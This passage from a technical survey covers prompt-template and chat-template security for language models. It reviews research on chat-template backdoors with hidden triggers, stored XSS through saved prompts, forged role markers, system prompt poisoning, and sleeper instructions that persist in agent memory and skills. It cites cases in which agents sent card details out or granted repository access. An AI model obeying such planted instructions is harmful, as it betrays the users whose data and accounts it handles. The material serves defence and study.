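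Rendering templates in a separate process adds a second barrier. The main application sends the process a template and its values, and receives the finished text. If the process has no provider keys, database password or network access, an attacker who escapes the sandbox finds little to steal and has no direct way to send it out. LiteLLM's prompt-testing endpoint, for example, could have filled in templates without any of the proxy's secrets. The process should also have time and memory limits, since even a sandboxed template can contain a loop that keeps the server busy. A platform with many customers should start a new process for each one. Otherwise, a malicious template could remain in the process and read another customer's documents.

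The main application still has to treat the finished text as untrusted data.

### Templates that change when a trigger appears

Sandboxes permit conditions and loops because legitimate templates use them. A malicious author can therefore write a template that produces one text for a reviewer and another for a chosen victim without breaking the engine's rules. For example, a template for summarising contracts could add a hidden instruction only when the contract mentions a particular company. A reviewer who tests it on a contract that doesn't mention that company sees a normal prompt and gets a normal summary.

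The template engine determines which conditions a template can use. Jinja2 can test whether a value contains a phrase. Mustache can normally test only whether a value is present, so a reviewer would have to try each optional slot both full and empty. An f-string template with simple slots has no conditions, so its fixed words are the same every time.

The best evidence about such triggers comes from chat templates, which are related to saved prompts but work one level lower. A chat template is a small program, often written in Jinja2, that runs on every request and converts the conversation into the format the model expects, including the role delimiters. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come with a chat template. In GGUF, a common file format for compressed versions of these models, the template is in the same file as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

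Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only the template in such files and left the weights alone. In simplified notation, their modified template $T'$ works as follows:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \parallel T(m) & \text{if the latest user message in } m \text{ contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the conversation, $T$ is the original template, $\tau$ is the trigger phrase and $\pi$ is the attacker's instruction, which the altered template puts before everything else as part of the system prompt. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so tests of the model's behaviour that don't include the trigger can't tell them apart. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

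The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families. They ran each model with the clean and the modified template, and with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the hidden instruction from that of the phrase. In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 0.896 with the clean template and no trigger to 0.148 with the modified template and the trigger. The trigger alone and the modified template alone made little difference. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become a medical doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

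In a second experiment, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. Models did so in 90% of triggered attempts when the address was visible, 81% when hidden in an HTML comment and 67% when encoded. They never did so without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results in four different programs for running them, which is unsurprising, since each program executes the same template before the model receives any input.

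Agents acted on the hidden text. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a modified template that activated when two labels from a payment form appeared. In all four triggered trials on a mock shop, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing prompt injection in agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered attempts with one model, 69% with another and only 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute the lower figure to Qwen3-8B focusing on the user's task or running out of space while reasoning, not to a refusal.

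Several defences against prompt injection barely affected these results, because they guard against text that arrives later, such as an email the agent opens. One defence, adding warnings to the prompt, cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36% on a second set of tasks, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, tested a simpler attack, in which the template always inserts the same English instruction and the model, not the template, checks for the trigger. The instruction told the model to give a particular answer whenever a sentence contained a trigger, such as the letters "cf". With Llama-3.1-70B, the word trigger worked in more than 99% of cases on three sets of classification tasks and 94% on a fourth, but only 36% on product reviews. With Mistral-Small, it did no better than chance on product reviews.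 The researchers could not change the templates of the three commercial models they tested, so they put the instruction directly into the system prompt. The attack worked more consistently on those models, with success rates above 90% on every set.

A reviewer can find the malicious instruction in Wang's template by rendering it with any sample text, because the instruction is always there, but rendering Fogel's template reveals nothing unless the sample contains the trigger. The reviewer has to read the template string instead, and Fogel's team notes that an attacker can encode the trigger so that even the source looks innocuous.

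Both attacks got past the checks the researchers tried. Fogel and colleagues uploaded modified files to Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, and its scans raised no warning. Those scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and these templates contain neither. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* adds that a model's page can display a clean template while the file people download contains a different one. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge their malicious templates. It flagged no templates in 35 of the 40 combinations of model, task and trigger type.

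Comparing a template line by line with the original publisher's version would reveal an added condition. Fogel and colleagues recommend this check but say that it would also flag the many organisations that customise templates for good reasons. A saved prompt has no outside publisher, but it can be compared with its last approved version instead.

Neither study tested saved prompts, and the percentages may not carry over. The hidden text in both attacks normally sits in the system prompt, whereas many platforms send a saved prompt as the user's message. When Wang and colleagues moved their instruction from the system role to the user role, it worked less often on all five sets of tasks. Attackers do not appear to have adopted the method widely. In early 2026, Hodgkinson collected metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk (*Trust at Inference Time*). He narrowed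 it down to roughly 50 templates worth reading and found none malicious. Fogel's team counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face that April, so his grouping must have been much coarser or his collection less complete.

### From a slash command to a script in the browser

CVE-2025-64495 in Open WebUI let an attack run in a user's browser when they picked a saved prompt from the slash-command menu, before they sent anything. The attack needed neither a template engine nor a model.

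Open WebUI can insert a saved prompt into the chat box as plain text or with its formatting, such as headings and bold type. Authors write the formatting in Markdown, a simple notation that uses asterisks and similar marks, and the browser needs HTML, the language of web pages. GitHub's *Open WebUI vulnerable to Stored DOM XSS via prompts* (2025) traces what happened to the text when a user had chosen to keep the formatting:

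1. The user typed the slash command, and the application fetched the prompt's text.
2. A library called marked converted the Markdown to HTML. Markdown allows authors to include HTML of their own, and marked's documentation warns that it does not remove anything dangerous.
3. The application assigned the result to innerHTML, a property that makes the browser interpret a string as part of a page.
4. The browser ran any script that the author had attached to an HTML element.

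The application created the HTML in a temporary element that was not yet on the page, but the script still ran. The conversion in the second step disrupted scripts containing quotation marks, but the people who reported the flaw found a way to write one without them.

The browser treated the script as part of Open WebUI and gave it the same access as the user's own page. The script could read the user's session token from the browser's local storage and send it to the attacker. This token proves to the server that a user has logged in, so the attacker could use the victim's account without a password.

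If the victim was an administrator, an attacker who saved a malicious prompt could take over the server, even though the prompt itself never ran there. Open WebUI lets administrators add Python functions that run on the server. A script in an administrator's browser could send the request to create such a function, and the server would accept it as the administrator's own. The reporters used this method to get a command line on the server.

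Two conditions limited the attack. Ordinary users cannot create prompts unless an administrator gives them permission, and the victim must have switched on the setting "Insert Prompt as Rich Text", which is off by default. The first condition gives less protection in organisations that encourage staff to share prompts, because they have to grant that permission. The second protected most users, assuming that most had not changed the setting. NVD's *CVE-2025-64495 Detail* lists versions up to 0.6.34 as vulnerable and 0.6.35 as fixed.

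### Keeping a saved script from running

Displaying templates as plain text would have prevented this flaw, which is why users who had left the rich-text setting off were safe from it. Plain text also helps reviewers notice any HTML. It is a sensible default for template libraries, editors and version histories, which rarely need formatting. Prompts with tables or headings are harder to read as plain text, but the display doesn't change the words the model receives.

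Where authors do need formatting, the application has to sanitise the HTML by removing every element and attribute that could run a script. GitHub's advisory recommends doing this with DOMPurify, a library written for the purpose, immediately before the HTML reaches the page. A filter that checks the Markdown before conversion can miss HTML that the converter produces, and later code that edits sanitised HTML can make it dangerous again. Sanitising only when an author saves a template also misses text that enters the database through an import or a direct edit. As with the ownership checks in Open WebUI's version history, developers have to remember the step on every page that shows the text, which is easier with a single shared function for displaying templates.

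A content security policy limits the damage when someone forgets to sanitise. It is a list of rules, sent by the server with a page, that controls which scripts the browser may run and which other servers the page may contact. A policy that forbids scripts embedded in the page's HTML would probably have blocked the Open WebUI attack, because the script arrived inside the prompt. Limiting which outside servers the page could contact would also have made it harder to send a stolen token away. However, many applications use embedded scripts themselves, and their developers have to move these into separate files before they can forbid embedded scripts. A policy that allows any script file from the platform's own server is also little help if users can upload files there.

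A server can guard against the theft more directly by putting the session token in a cookie marked HttpOnly, which the browser sends with each request but hides from scripts on the page. A script in a malicious prompt then could not copy the token for later use.

A malicious script that cannot read the session token could still act while the victim has the page open, because the browser would attach the cookie to any request the script sent to Open WebUI. Hiding the token from scripts would therefore not have stopped the attack on administrators. To block it, the server could ask for the administrator's password again before accepting new Python code. Administrators can also use an ordinary account for everyday chats, so that a script in a colleague's prompt cannot act with administrator rights.

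## How values filled into a template become instructions

A harmless template can produce a malicious prompt if an attacker wrote the document inserted into it. Even when the template engine runs no code, the model may treat part of the document as an instruction from the user or the platform.

### How a document can imitate a system message

After the platform joins the system prompt, the template and the document into one text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into a sequence of numbered pieces called tokens. This sequence includes the role delimiters. Some chat formats use ordinary words for these, such as "Human:" at the start of a line. Others use reserved tokens, which a model's developer sets aside for the purpose.

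An attacker can type delimiters into a document as ordinary text. A sales report might contain the delimiter that ends the user's message, then the one that opens a system message, then an instruction to recommend a particular supplier. If the tokenizer converts the typed delimiters into reserved tokens, the model receives the same kind of sequence as it would if the platform had added a second system message.

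*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested how often this conversion happens in 256 of the most downloaded chat models on a public hub. Every model's tokenizer converted some text in a user's message into a reserved token. The models were all open-weight, and commercial services may filter the same text before it reaches the model.

### What escaping does to a forged marker

Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building LLM applications, supports several template formats, including Handlebars, which developers also use for web pages. A slot in double braces, such as `{{document}}`, escapes the value by replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML with harmless codes. A slot in triple braces inserts the value unchanged. The Handlebars documentation presents the escaped form as the safe default, which is correct for a web page.

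Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether escaping also protects a prompt. Handlebars replaces angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs. It leaves square brackets, colons and hashes alone, because they have no special meaning in HTML. With the word "role" standing in for a real role name, an escaped slot has this effect on four styles of marker:

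```
Value:     <role>         [role]   ### role   role:
Rendered:  &lt;role&gt;   [role]   ### role   role:
```

Only the first marker changes. Rashidi calculated the share of each chat format's markers that come through escaping intact, which doesn't require a model:

| Chat format | Characters that form its markers | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatML | Angle brackets | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 | Angle brackets | 0.00 |
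| XML-style tags | Angle brackets | 0.00 |
| Llama-2 | Angle brackets for system text, square brackets for the user's turn | 0.33 |
| Markdown headings | Hashes | 1.00 |
| Human:/Assistant: | A word and a colon | 1.00 |

The escaped default therefore protects against forged markers in some chat formats but not in others, and developers get no warning about which formats are unprotected.

Rashidi then measured how models respond. Each of 16 scenarios gave the model an ordinary task, such as summarising a document or sorting email, and a secret that it must not reveal. The attacker controlled only the text in the slot and tried to make the model either abandon its task and output a marker word (task hijacking) or reveal the secret.

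The experiment tested each goal in both raw and escaped slots, with seven families of delimiter. Six were the formats above, and the seventh was a control, a bare instruction without role markers. Three repetitions on four models made 5,760 trials, including trials with harmless documents for comparison. The harmless documents never produced the marker word or the secret.

| Model | Task hijacked, raw slot | Task hijacked, escaped slot | Secret revealed, raw slot | Secret revealed, escaped slot |
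|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Escaping clearly reduced task hijacking on GPT-4o mini and had a smaller effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other differences could be due to chance. On GPT-4o mini, the drop came from the formats whose markers are changed by escaping. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 12% with Llama-3 markers, from 33% to 0% with Llama-2 markers and from 94% to 75% with XML-style tags. It stayed at 100% with Human:/Assistant: and at 88% with Markdown headings.

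The bare instruction in the control group worked as well as most of the forged markers. It hijacked GPT-4o mini in about 90% of trials and the other two OpenAI models in at least 94%, whether or not the slot was escaped. An attacker did not need to forge a role to control these models. Escaping does not stop a bare instruction because it cannot remove anything from an ordinary English sentence.

Rashidi sent each rendered prompt as a single user message, so the models probably received forged markers as ordinary text. A server that converts these markers into reserved tokens might be easier to attack, and Rashidi regards the measured effect of raw slots as a lower bound for such servers. The four models are small or old, and each result for a single format rests on only 16 scenarios because the repetitions reused the same prompts. The study has one author, and other researchers would need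 to repeat it before anyone could rely on the exact percentages.

### When an application accepts false role labels

In some applications, an attacker can set the role labels directly without having to forge markers. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website and found them on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024.

Eight of the plugins, which ran on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send back earlier messages with each new one. The plugins did not check whether anyone had altered these messages. A visitor could therefore insert an answer the chatbot had never given or, with seven of the eight plugins, a new system message.

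The researchers tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking the chatbot directly for its system prompt worked in 1% of attempts. A forged system message raised the success rate to 56%, and a forged assistant message raised it to 55%.

They also built a local copy of such a chatbot and tested it with 11 commercial models. Five of these, all from OpenAI, accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, so the three roles can be compared directly. The chatbot's instructions told it to refuse tasks unrelated to its job, and the attacker wanted it to write code. On average, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts when sent as a system message, 22% as an assistant message and none as a user message.

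Keeping visitors in the user role protected the chatbot's tools less well. In another test, the attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in the company's Slack workspace. All three of Google's Gemini models posted it every time the request came in an ordinary user message. Stricter system prompts did not help.

Fifteen plugins could also copy website text into the prompt, including anything customers had written there. A customer's review then works like a value filled into a saved template. On 100 randomly chosen shops, 13 chatbots repeated details from reviews when the researchers asked about them. The researchers did not plant anything on these sites.

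In their local copy, the researchers planted a review that told the chatbot to search for a competitor's products and show the results. The attack succeeded in 32–41% of attempts when the software added the review to the system prompt. It succeeded in 6–13% when the software put the review under the tool role, a label for search results and other outside data, which models learn to trust least. Seven of the real plugins used the system role for such text.

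The developer of the most popular plugin moved the conversation history to its own server after Kaya's team reported the flaw in October 2024. Another widely used plugin stayed vulnerable because some of its features depend on changing earlier messages, though it now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. If the server signed each message, a plugin could keep the history in the browser and still reject forged messages.

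### Copying a model's own chat format

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested attacks in which the attacker cannot change the real role labels and must forge them inside text that an agent retrieves. They wrapped a malicious instruction in the target model's own role markers and placed it in a tool result, such as a web page or a file. For comparison, they placed a plain-text version in the same position.

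Across six open-weight models, the forged markers raised the average attack success rate from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, a standard set of agent tasks, and from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo. The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, success against GLM-4.5 rose from 0% to 57%, while success against Grok-2 barely changed. The researchers suggest that Grok-2's chat format partly protected it because weak role markers give a forged message less authority.

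In one version of the attack, the same markers simulate a whole conversation in which a fake user and a fake assistant discuss the malicious step until it seems like a normal part of the task. This version increased the average success rate on InjecAgent to 52%.

Attackers can succeed without knowing the target's exact format. Using the format of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6% to 40%. On the same tasks, other models' formats mostly made the attack less effective against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that combined several formats in one document succeeded more often than plain text on all three models tested.

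A platform might respond by deleting anything that matches a known role marker. To test this defence, Chang and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the characters in the chat format around their instruction. The attacks still worked better than plain-text ones, which suggests that models respond even to text that only resembles a marker. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

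### Why wording can override a role label

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for these results in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. During training, they placed identical web text inside different role markers so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

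They then took users' messages from real conversations and labelled them as tool results. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76–88%. The text's user-like style influenced the models' internal activity more than the label did.

The researchers also hid a command to upload a file of secrets in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied the words around the command, for example by adding a sentence claiming that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the commands in the group that the probes rated least like user text and 70% in the group rated most like it.

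Role labels have some influence on how models behave, but an attacker can often outweigh them with wording. In the chatbot experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the role label made a large difference to whether a model obeyed a request to write code. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in a model's internal representations, but that seems too strong as a description of how models behave.

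Escaping cannot replace separation because it changes only particular characters, and an attacker can avoid those characters or claim in plain English to be the user. Separation identifies a passage as data whatever the passage contains. The model may still treat the passage as instructions, but without separation it can distinguish data from instructions only by the wording.

### Keeping instructions and values apart

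A platform can put the instruction and the document in separate messages, so that "Summarise {document} for a manager" becomes a request to summarise the document that follows. The document should have the least trusted role that the model supports. The plugin experiments support this choice, since planted reviews succeeded least often in the tool role, although some still succeeded.

Semantic Kernel uses escaping to help keep inserted values separate from instructions. Developers write a template with tags for each message, and Semantic Kernel converts the rendered text into messages with roles. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) explains that an inserted value could once close the user's message early and open a new system message. Semantic Kernel now escapes every inserted value by default, splits the text into messages and only then restores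 the original characters, so a forged tag stays inside the user's message.

This works because the escaping matches the software that reads the tags, unlike in the single-message prompts in Rashidi's experiment. It still requires every value to be escaped. Earlier versions of Semantic Kernel escaped only plain strings, so a first name inside a customer record entered the prompt unescaped. According to Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025), the toolkit now stops with an error when it receives such a record, and the developer has to escape each field and then switch off automatic escaping for that record.

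**Reserved tokens.** Even separate messages end up in one sequence, so the software that runs the model has to stop a document from producing reserved tokens. The split_special_tokens option in Hugging Face's tokenizers converts typed markers into ordinary text, but only for tokens that the model's publisher has registered as special. *Nameless Tokenization* found that 56.2% of the models it tested had at least one control token not registered as special.

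*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes the same gap in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library. Some of the tokens that the Hugging Face option misses mark tool calls and their results, so the gap matters for agents. Developers can close it by listing every control token the model's chat template produces and testing each one. This prevents exact copies of control tokens, but not text that only resembles them.

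A platform can surround a value with tags that identify it as data, or encode it so that it looks different from instructions. Microsoft (2025) uses a version called Spotlighting as one of several layers of defence. If the platform uses tags, it needs to stop an attacker from ending the data section early by typing the closing tag. It can do this by escaping that tag inside the value or choosing a random one for each request.

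The evidence for marking is mixed. When the chatbot's software inserted website text as a separate system message, tags cut the success rate of planted reviews against OpenAI's models from 38% to 8% with the least strict system prompt. When it inserted the text as an assistant message, the same tags raised the success rate against Gemini models from 30% to 60%. In tests by Chang and colleagues on Qwen-3 and Grok-3, forged chat formats succeeded more often against data markers than a plain instruction did without any defence.

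Developers train many commercial models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. The chatbot that refused to write code for an ordinary visitor shows the benefit. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can still give too much weight to a lower-priority request. Researchers are still producing new training data for the hierarchy, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026).

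The hierarchy ranks messages by role. If a platform renders a template and a document into one user message, both have the same rank, so the hierarchy gives the model no reason to prefer the template. This is common with saved prompts, which people often run as their own message.

**Training models to separate instructions from data.** A method called StruQ addresses this case by using reserved tokens to divide the input into an instruction section and a data section. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) sets out the training. Each adversarial example $x$ contains a genuine instruction, a document and a second instruction planted in the document. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

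$$-\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the correct response to the genuine instruction. The model thus learns to answer that instruction and ignore the planted one. A later method, SecAlign, also shows the model the response that the attacker wanted and trains it to prefer the correct one. Both methods change the model itself, so a platform that rents a commercial model usually cannot add them.

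Tests of such models often use a fixed list of attacks. *SecOPD* (2026) uses six, including one that imitates the end of a finished answer and then adds a new instruction. Attackers can adapt instead. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that known handwritten attacks almost never succeeded against StruQ models, but about 60% succeeded when a program optimised the attack text against the model. That program needs access to the model's weights, which an attacker has for an open-weight model but not usually for a commercial one.

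A low attack success rate can also result from a broken model. SecAlign's developers reported a rate of 0.5% on InjecAgent, but *Heads of Security* (2026) reran the test and found that 90–95% of the SecAlign model's outputs did not follow the required format. The scoring counts each of those outputs as a failed attack, even though an agent that produces them could not carry out the user's request either.

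## What a malicious saved instruction does in later sessions

Unlike a hostile document that fills a template slot in one conversation, a hostile saved instruction affects every conversation that loads it. If a user gets a strange answer and opens a new chat to escape it, the platform may load the same instruction again.

Saved instructions also often have a privileged position. Custom instructions and those of a shared assistant typically reach the model in the system prompt, where it is trained to expect instructions from its developer. In the chatbot experiments by Kaya and colleagues, planted reviews succeeded several times as often in the system prompt as under the tool role. The user may also never see the text. People who run a colleague's assistant may have no access to its system prompt, and someone who saved custom instructions months ago has little reason to reread them before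 each chat.

### When an attacker controls the system prompt

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) observed that existing research dealt mainly with threats from users' prompts and models' output. They drew attention to persistent attacks through the system prompt.

An attacker who wants a template to stay in use needs it to work well most of the time. If the attacker used the system prompt to make all of the assistant's answers worse, its users would soon become suspicious.

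*SPECTRE* (Pham and Le, 2025), published at a 2026 conference as *PARASITE*, tested a more selective attack. The attacker uploads a system prompt to a public library under a harmless description, such as a history tutor. The prompt is meant to make the model answer one chosen question wrongly and nearly all others normally. The attacker needs only ordinary paid access to the model, and tuning a prompt for one target question cost about two dollars.

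The researchers compared their poisoned prompts with ordinary handwritten ones. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures how closely its words match those of the correct answer.

| Model | Other questions, ordinary prompt | Other questions, poisoned prompt | Target question, ordinary prompt | Target question, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.0 | 33.4 |
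| Llama 2 13B | 85.0 | 66.8 | 96.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.1 | 44.0 | 100.0 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 50.3 | 95.5 | 34.9 |

The target scores come from 100 rewordings that the attacker had not used to tune the prompt, so the attack did not depend on one exact phrase. But it was less selective than intended, and scores on other questions fell by 6 to 18 points. Pham and Le attribute this to a trade-off in which pushing a model towards a false belief on one subject also disturbs its answers on related ones. A careful user who compared the prompt with a plain one might notice the loss, but most people who download a prompt have nothing to compare it with. All four models tested are small and old.

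The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested contain a condition that a reviewer could find in the source. These poisoned prompts don't need such a condition, because the attack depends on how the model responds to their wording.

### Following an instruction from one session to the next

Pham and Le ran their experiments with the hostile text already in the system prompt. Xie and colleagues measured how often such text reaches it, following the text through the four stages of a cross-session attack: injection, persistence, incorporation and activation.

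The researchers built an agent with a lasting memory, a folder of files and 14 tools, and gave it tasks in e-commerce, travel or finance. Each trial had two sessions. In the first, the agent received a request containing hostile text and could write to one store, such as its memory. The researchers then ended the session and deleted the conversation, keeping only what the agent had stored. In the second session, an honest user made an ordinary request. The study had 486 such cases, covered five models and repeated each test three times.

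The hostile text enters the system in every trial, so only the other three stages need a success rate:

$$\text{end-to-end success} = \underbrace{\frac{N_W}{N}}_{\text{write rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{N_I}{N_W}}_{\text{incorporation rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{N_A}{N_I}}_{\text{activation rate}} = \frac{N_A}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of valid attempts, and $N_W$ is the number in which the agent saved the attacker's content. $N_I$ is the number in which that content then entered the model's input in the second session, and $N_A$ is the number in which it also achieved the attacker's goal. Each rate is calculated only over attempts that passed the previous stage, so the intermediate counts cancel when the rates are multiplied.

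The e-commerce results show how differently the models behaved:

| Model | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

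For GLM-5.1, the formula gives 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.000 = 0.345, or 34.5%. The published figure is 34.6%, and a difference this small could come from rounding and from averaging the three repetitions.

GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B have fairly similar end-to-end attack success rates, for opposite reasons. GLM-5.1 seldom saved the hostile text, but the attack worked every time a later session loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B saved nearly all of it but then usually failed to do what the attacker wanted. A developer protecting GLM-5.1 would therefore look at what happens after the text is stored, because the model already blocks most attempts to save it.

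Across all models and domains, the attack succeeded in 41.9% of attempts. Multiplying the average write, incorporation and activation rates (77.4%, 86.3% and 64.6%) gives a slightly different figure, about 43.2%. Multiplying the three rates works for each model's own counts, but the product of several averages is generally not the average of the products. For example, averaging the e-commerce rates of GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B and then multiplying them gives 39.0%, while their actual end-to-end rates average 31.5%. The higher figure combines Llama-3.1-8B's high write rate with GLM-5.1's high activation rate, although neither model had both.

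The causes of failure also differed by stage. When the agent did not save the text, it had explicitly refused in 71.3% of cases. When saved text did not reach the later session, the agent had not searched its store at all in 79.4% of cases. When the text reached the model but had no effect, the most common reason (52.7%) was that the agent kept to its existing decision criteria.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most vulnerable model in all three domains, with attack success rates from 53.1% to 73.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, by far the oldest and smallest of the five, was the least vulnerable in all three. A more capable model may be more useful to an attacker because it is better at finding stored text and acting on it.

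### What the stored text can change

The success of attacks depended more on the attacker's goal than on the domain. Xie and colleagues divided goals into changing a fact the agent relies on, the actions it takes with its tools, and its preferences between options. Attacks on facts succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, attacks on actions in 35.5% and attacks on preferences in 6.8%.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent can accept a false fact as background information without discarding any information it already has. If a stored note gives the wrong refund deadline, for example, the agent may have no other deadline to compare it with. But a note telling it to favour one supplier competes with the criteria in its instructions and in the user's request. This explanation fits the main reason for activation failures. Attacks on preferences had a low average success rate, but they succeeded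 in 41.2% of attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance, although that result varied widely between repetitions.

Whether the text reached the later session also depended on where the agent stored it. Text in a store that the system always loads did so in 100% of cases, almost by definition, compared with only about 50% for text that the agent had to search for.

### Applying the formula to saved templates

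The study did not test saved prompt templates, so what follows is inference from its formula.

When a user pastes hostile text into a template and saves it, the write rate is close to 1 because the platform stores the exact words without a model that could refuse. This avoids the most common cause of write failures in the study.

Custom instructions are always loaded, so their incorporation rate is also 1 and the end-to-end rate equals the activation rate. If the study's average activation rate of 0.646 applied, a hostile custom instruction would succeed in about 65% of the conversations where it was relevant.

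A slash command reaches the model only when someone runs it. If a user runs a hostile command in one conversation out of twenty, the attack's success rate per conversation is 1 × 0.05 × 0.646, or about 3%. Over 200 conversations, the attack would still succeed six or seven times on average. When many people share the command, the number of runs matters more to the attacker than the rate per conversation, so a template that a whole department uses every morning is a better target than a command that one person rarely uses.

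A skill's name and description load in every session, but its instructions load only when the agent uses it. A hostile sentence in the description would therefore reach the model every time, even if the agent never used the skill. A reviewer with little time should still read the description as carefully as the instructions.

The activation rate is the least certain part of this calculation. The study measured it for text that an agent had written into its own stores, whereas custom instructions go in a place reserved for what the user or developer wants. Attacks on preferences might work much better there, because custom instructions are meant for stating preferences. But a newer model may be better at ignoring hostile text wherever it appears.

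### Instructions that wait for a trigger

An attacker may prefer a saved instruction that waits for a particular kind of request over one that acts in the next session. The delay makes the instruction harder to connect with its source, and it may pass several test runs without causing harm. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a sleeper attack. In one example, a web page tells an agent to also send the user's payment balance to an outside address the next time it uses its email tool. The agent does this only when the user later asks it to send an ordinary email.

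The researchers built 1,896 test cases and ran them on seven models. In every case except the baseline, the agent first came across hostile text in a tool's output and later received a harmless request that could trigger it. The text could persist until that request through three channels. In the session channel, the earlier conversation stayed in the model's input. In the memory channel, the agent wrote a note and retrieved it later. In the skill channel, the agent could revise its reusable instructions, which included 21 for broad categories of work and 309 for individual tools.

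The attacker planted one of three things: an instruction to be carried out later, an instruction to get a missing detail from the user before acting, or false information. For comparison, the researchers also tested whether the hostile text took effect in the same request in which the agent first read it. The table gives the average attack success rate across the seven models.

| What the attacker planted | Same request | Session | Memory | Skill |
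|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction that waits | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to obtain a missing detail first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Models that resisted an immediate attack often obeyed hostile instructions later. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 6.2% of hostile instructions in the request where it first read them, but 92.6% of those that came back through a skill. A skill is a set of instructions for a certain kind of work, so an extra step in it may look like part of the procedure. Of the three channels, skills are the most similar to saved templates.

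False information worked best in the session channel. As in Xie and colleagues' separate tests, an attacker did better by changing what the agent believed than by giving it orders. In a simulated online shop, the attacker's text gave the wrong product number for a discontinued item. When the user later asked the agent to remove that item, the agent used the correct tool but deleted the wrong product. A check on which tools the agent may use would have allowed the deletion.

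The attack that needs a missing detail almost never worked in a single request, but the agent can ask the user for that detail. In one test, Qwen3.5-Plus had saved hostile text in a skill for finding locations. When a simulated user asked for coffee shops, the agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user supplied both, and the agent gave the collaborator access to the repository before listing the coffee shops. A real user might well have refused, so this attack's success rate depends on how cooperative users are.

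Vulnerability varied by channel as well as by model. Llama-3.3-70B obeyed 42.0% of waiting instructions in the session channel and none in the skill channel, while GPT-5.4 obeyed none in the session channel and 34.6% in the skill channel. A platform that tests a model on one channel cannot assume the result holds for the others.

Stored text could also cause a successful attack after an earlier trigger had failed. Li and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had saved the text but the attack had failed, and tried another trigger in a fresh session. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a waiting instruction in memory, this raised the total success rate from 41.0% to 85.6%. For skills, the rate rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%, so repeated triggers helped much more where the agent had to retrieve a note from memory.

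False information planted in the skill channel lost less of its effect over time than false information planted in the session channel. When the researchers placed up to 20 interactions between planting the information and using it, the success rate fell from 68.5% to 63.1% in the skill channel and from 62.7% to 40.7% in the session channel. A long conversation may dilute an old message, but an agent can reread a skill whenever it does the relevant work.

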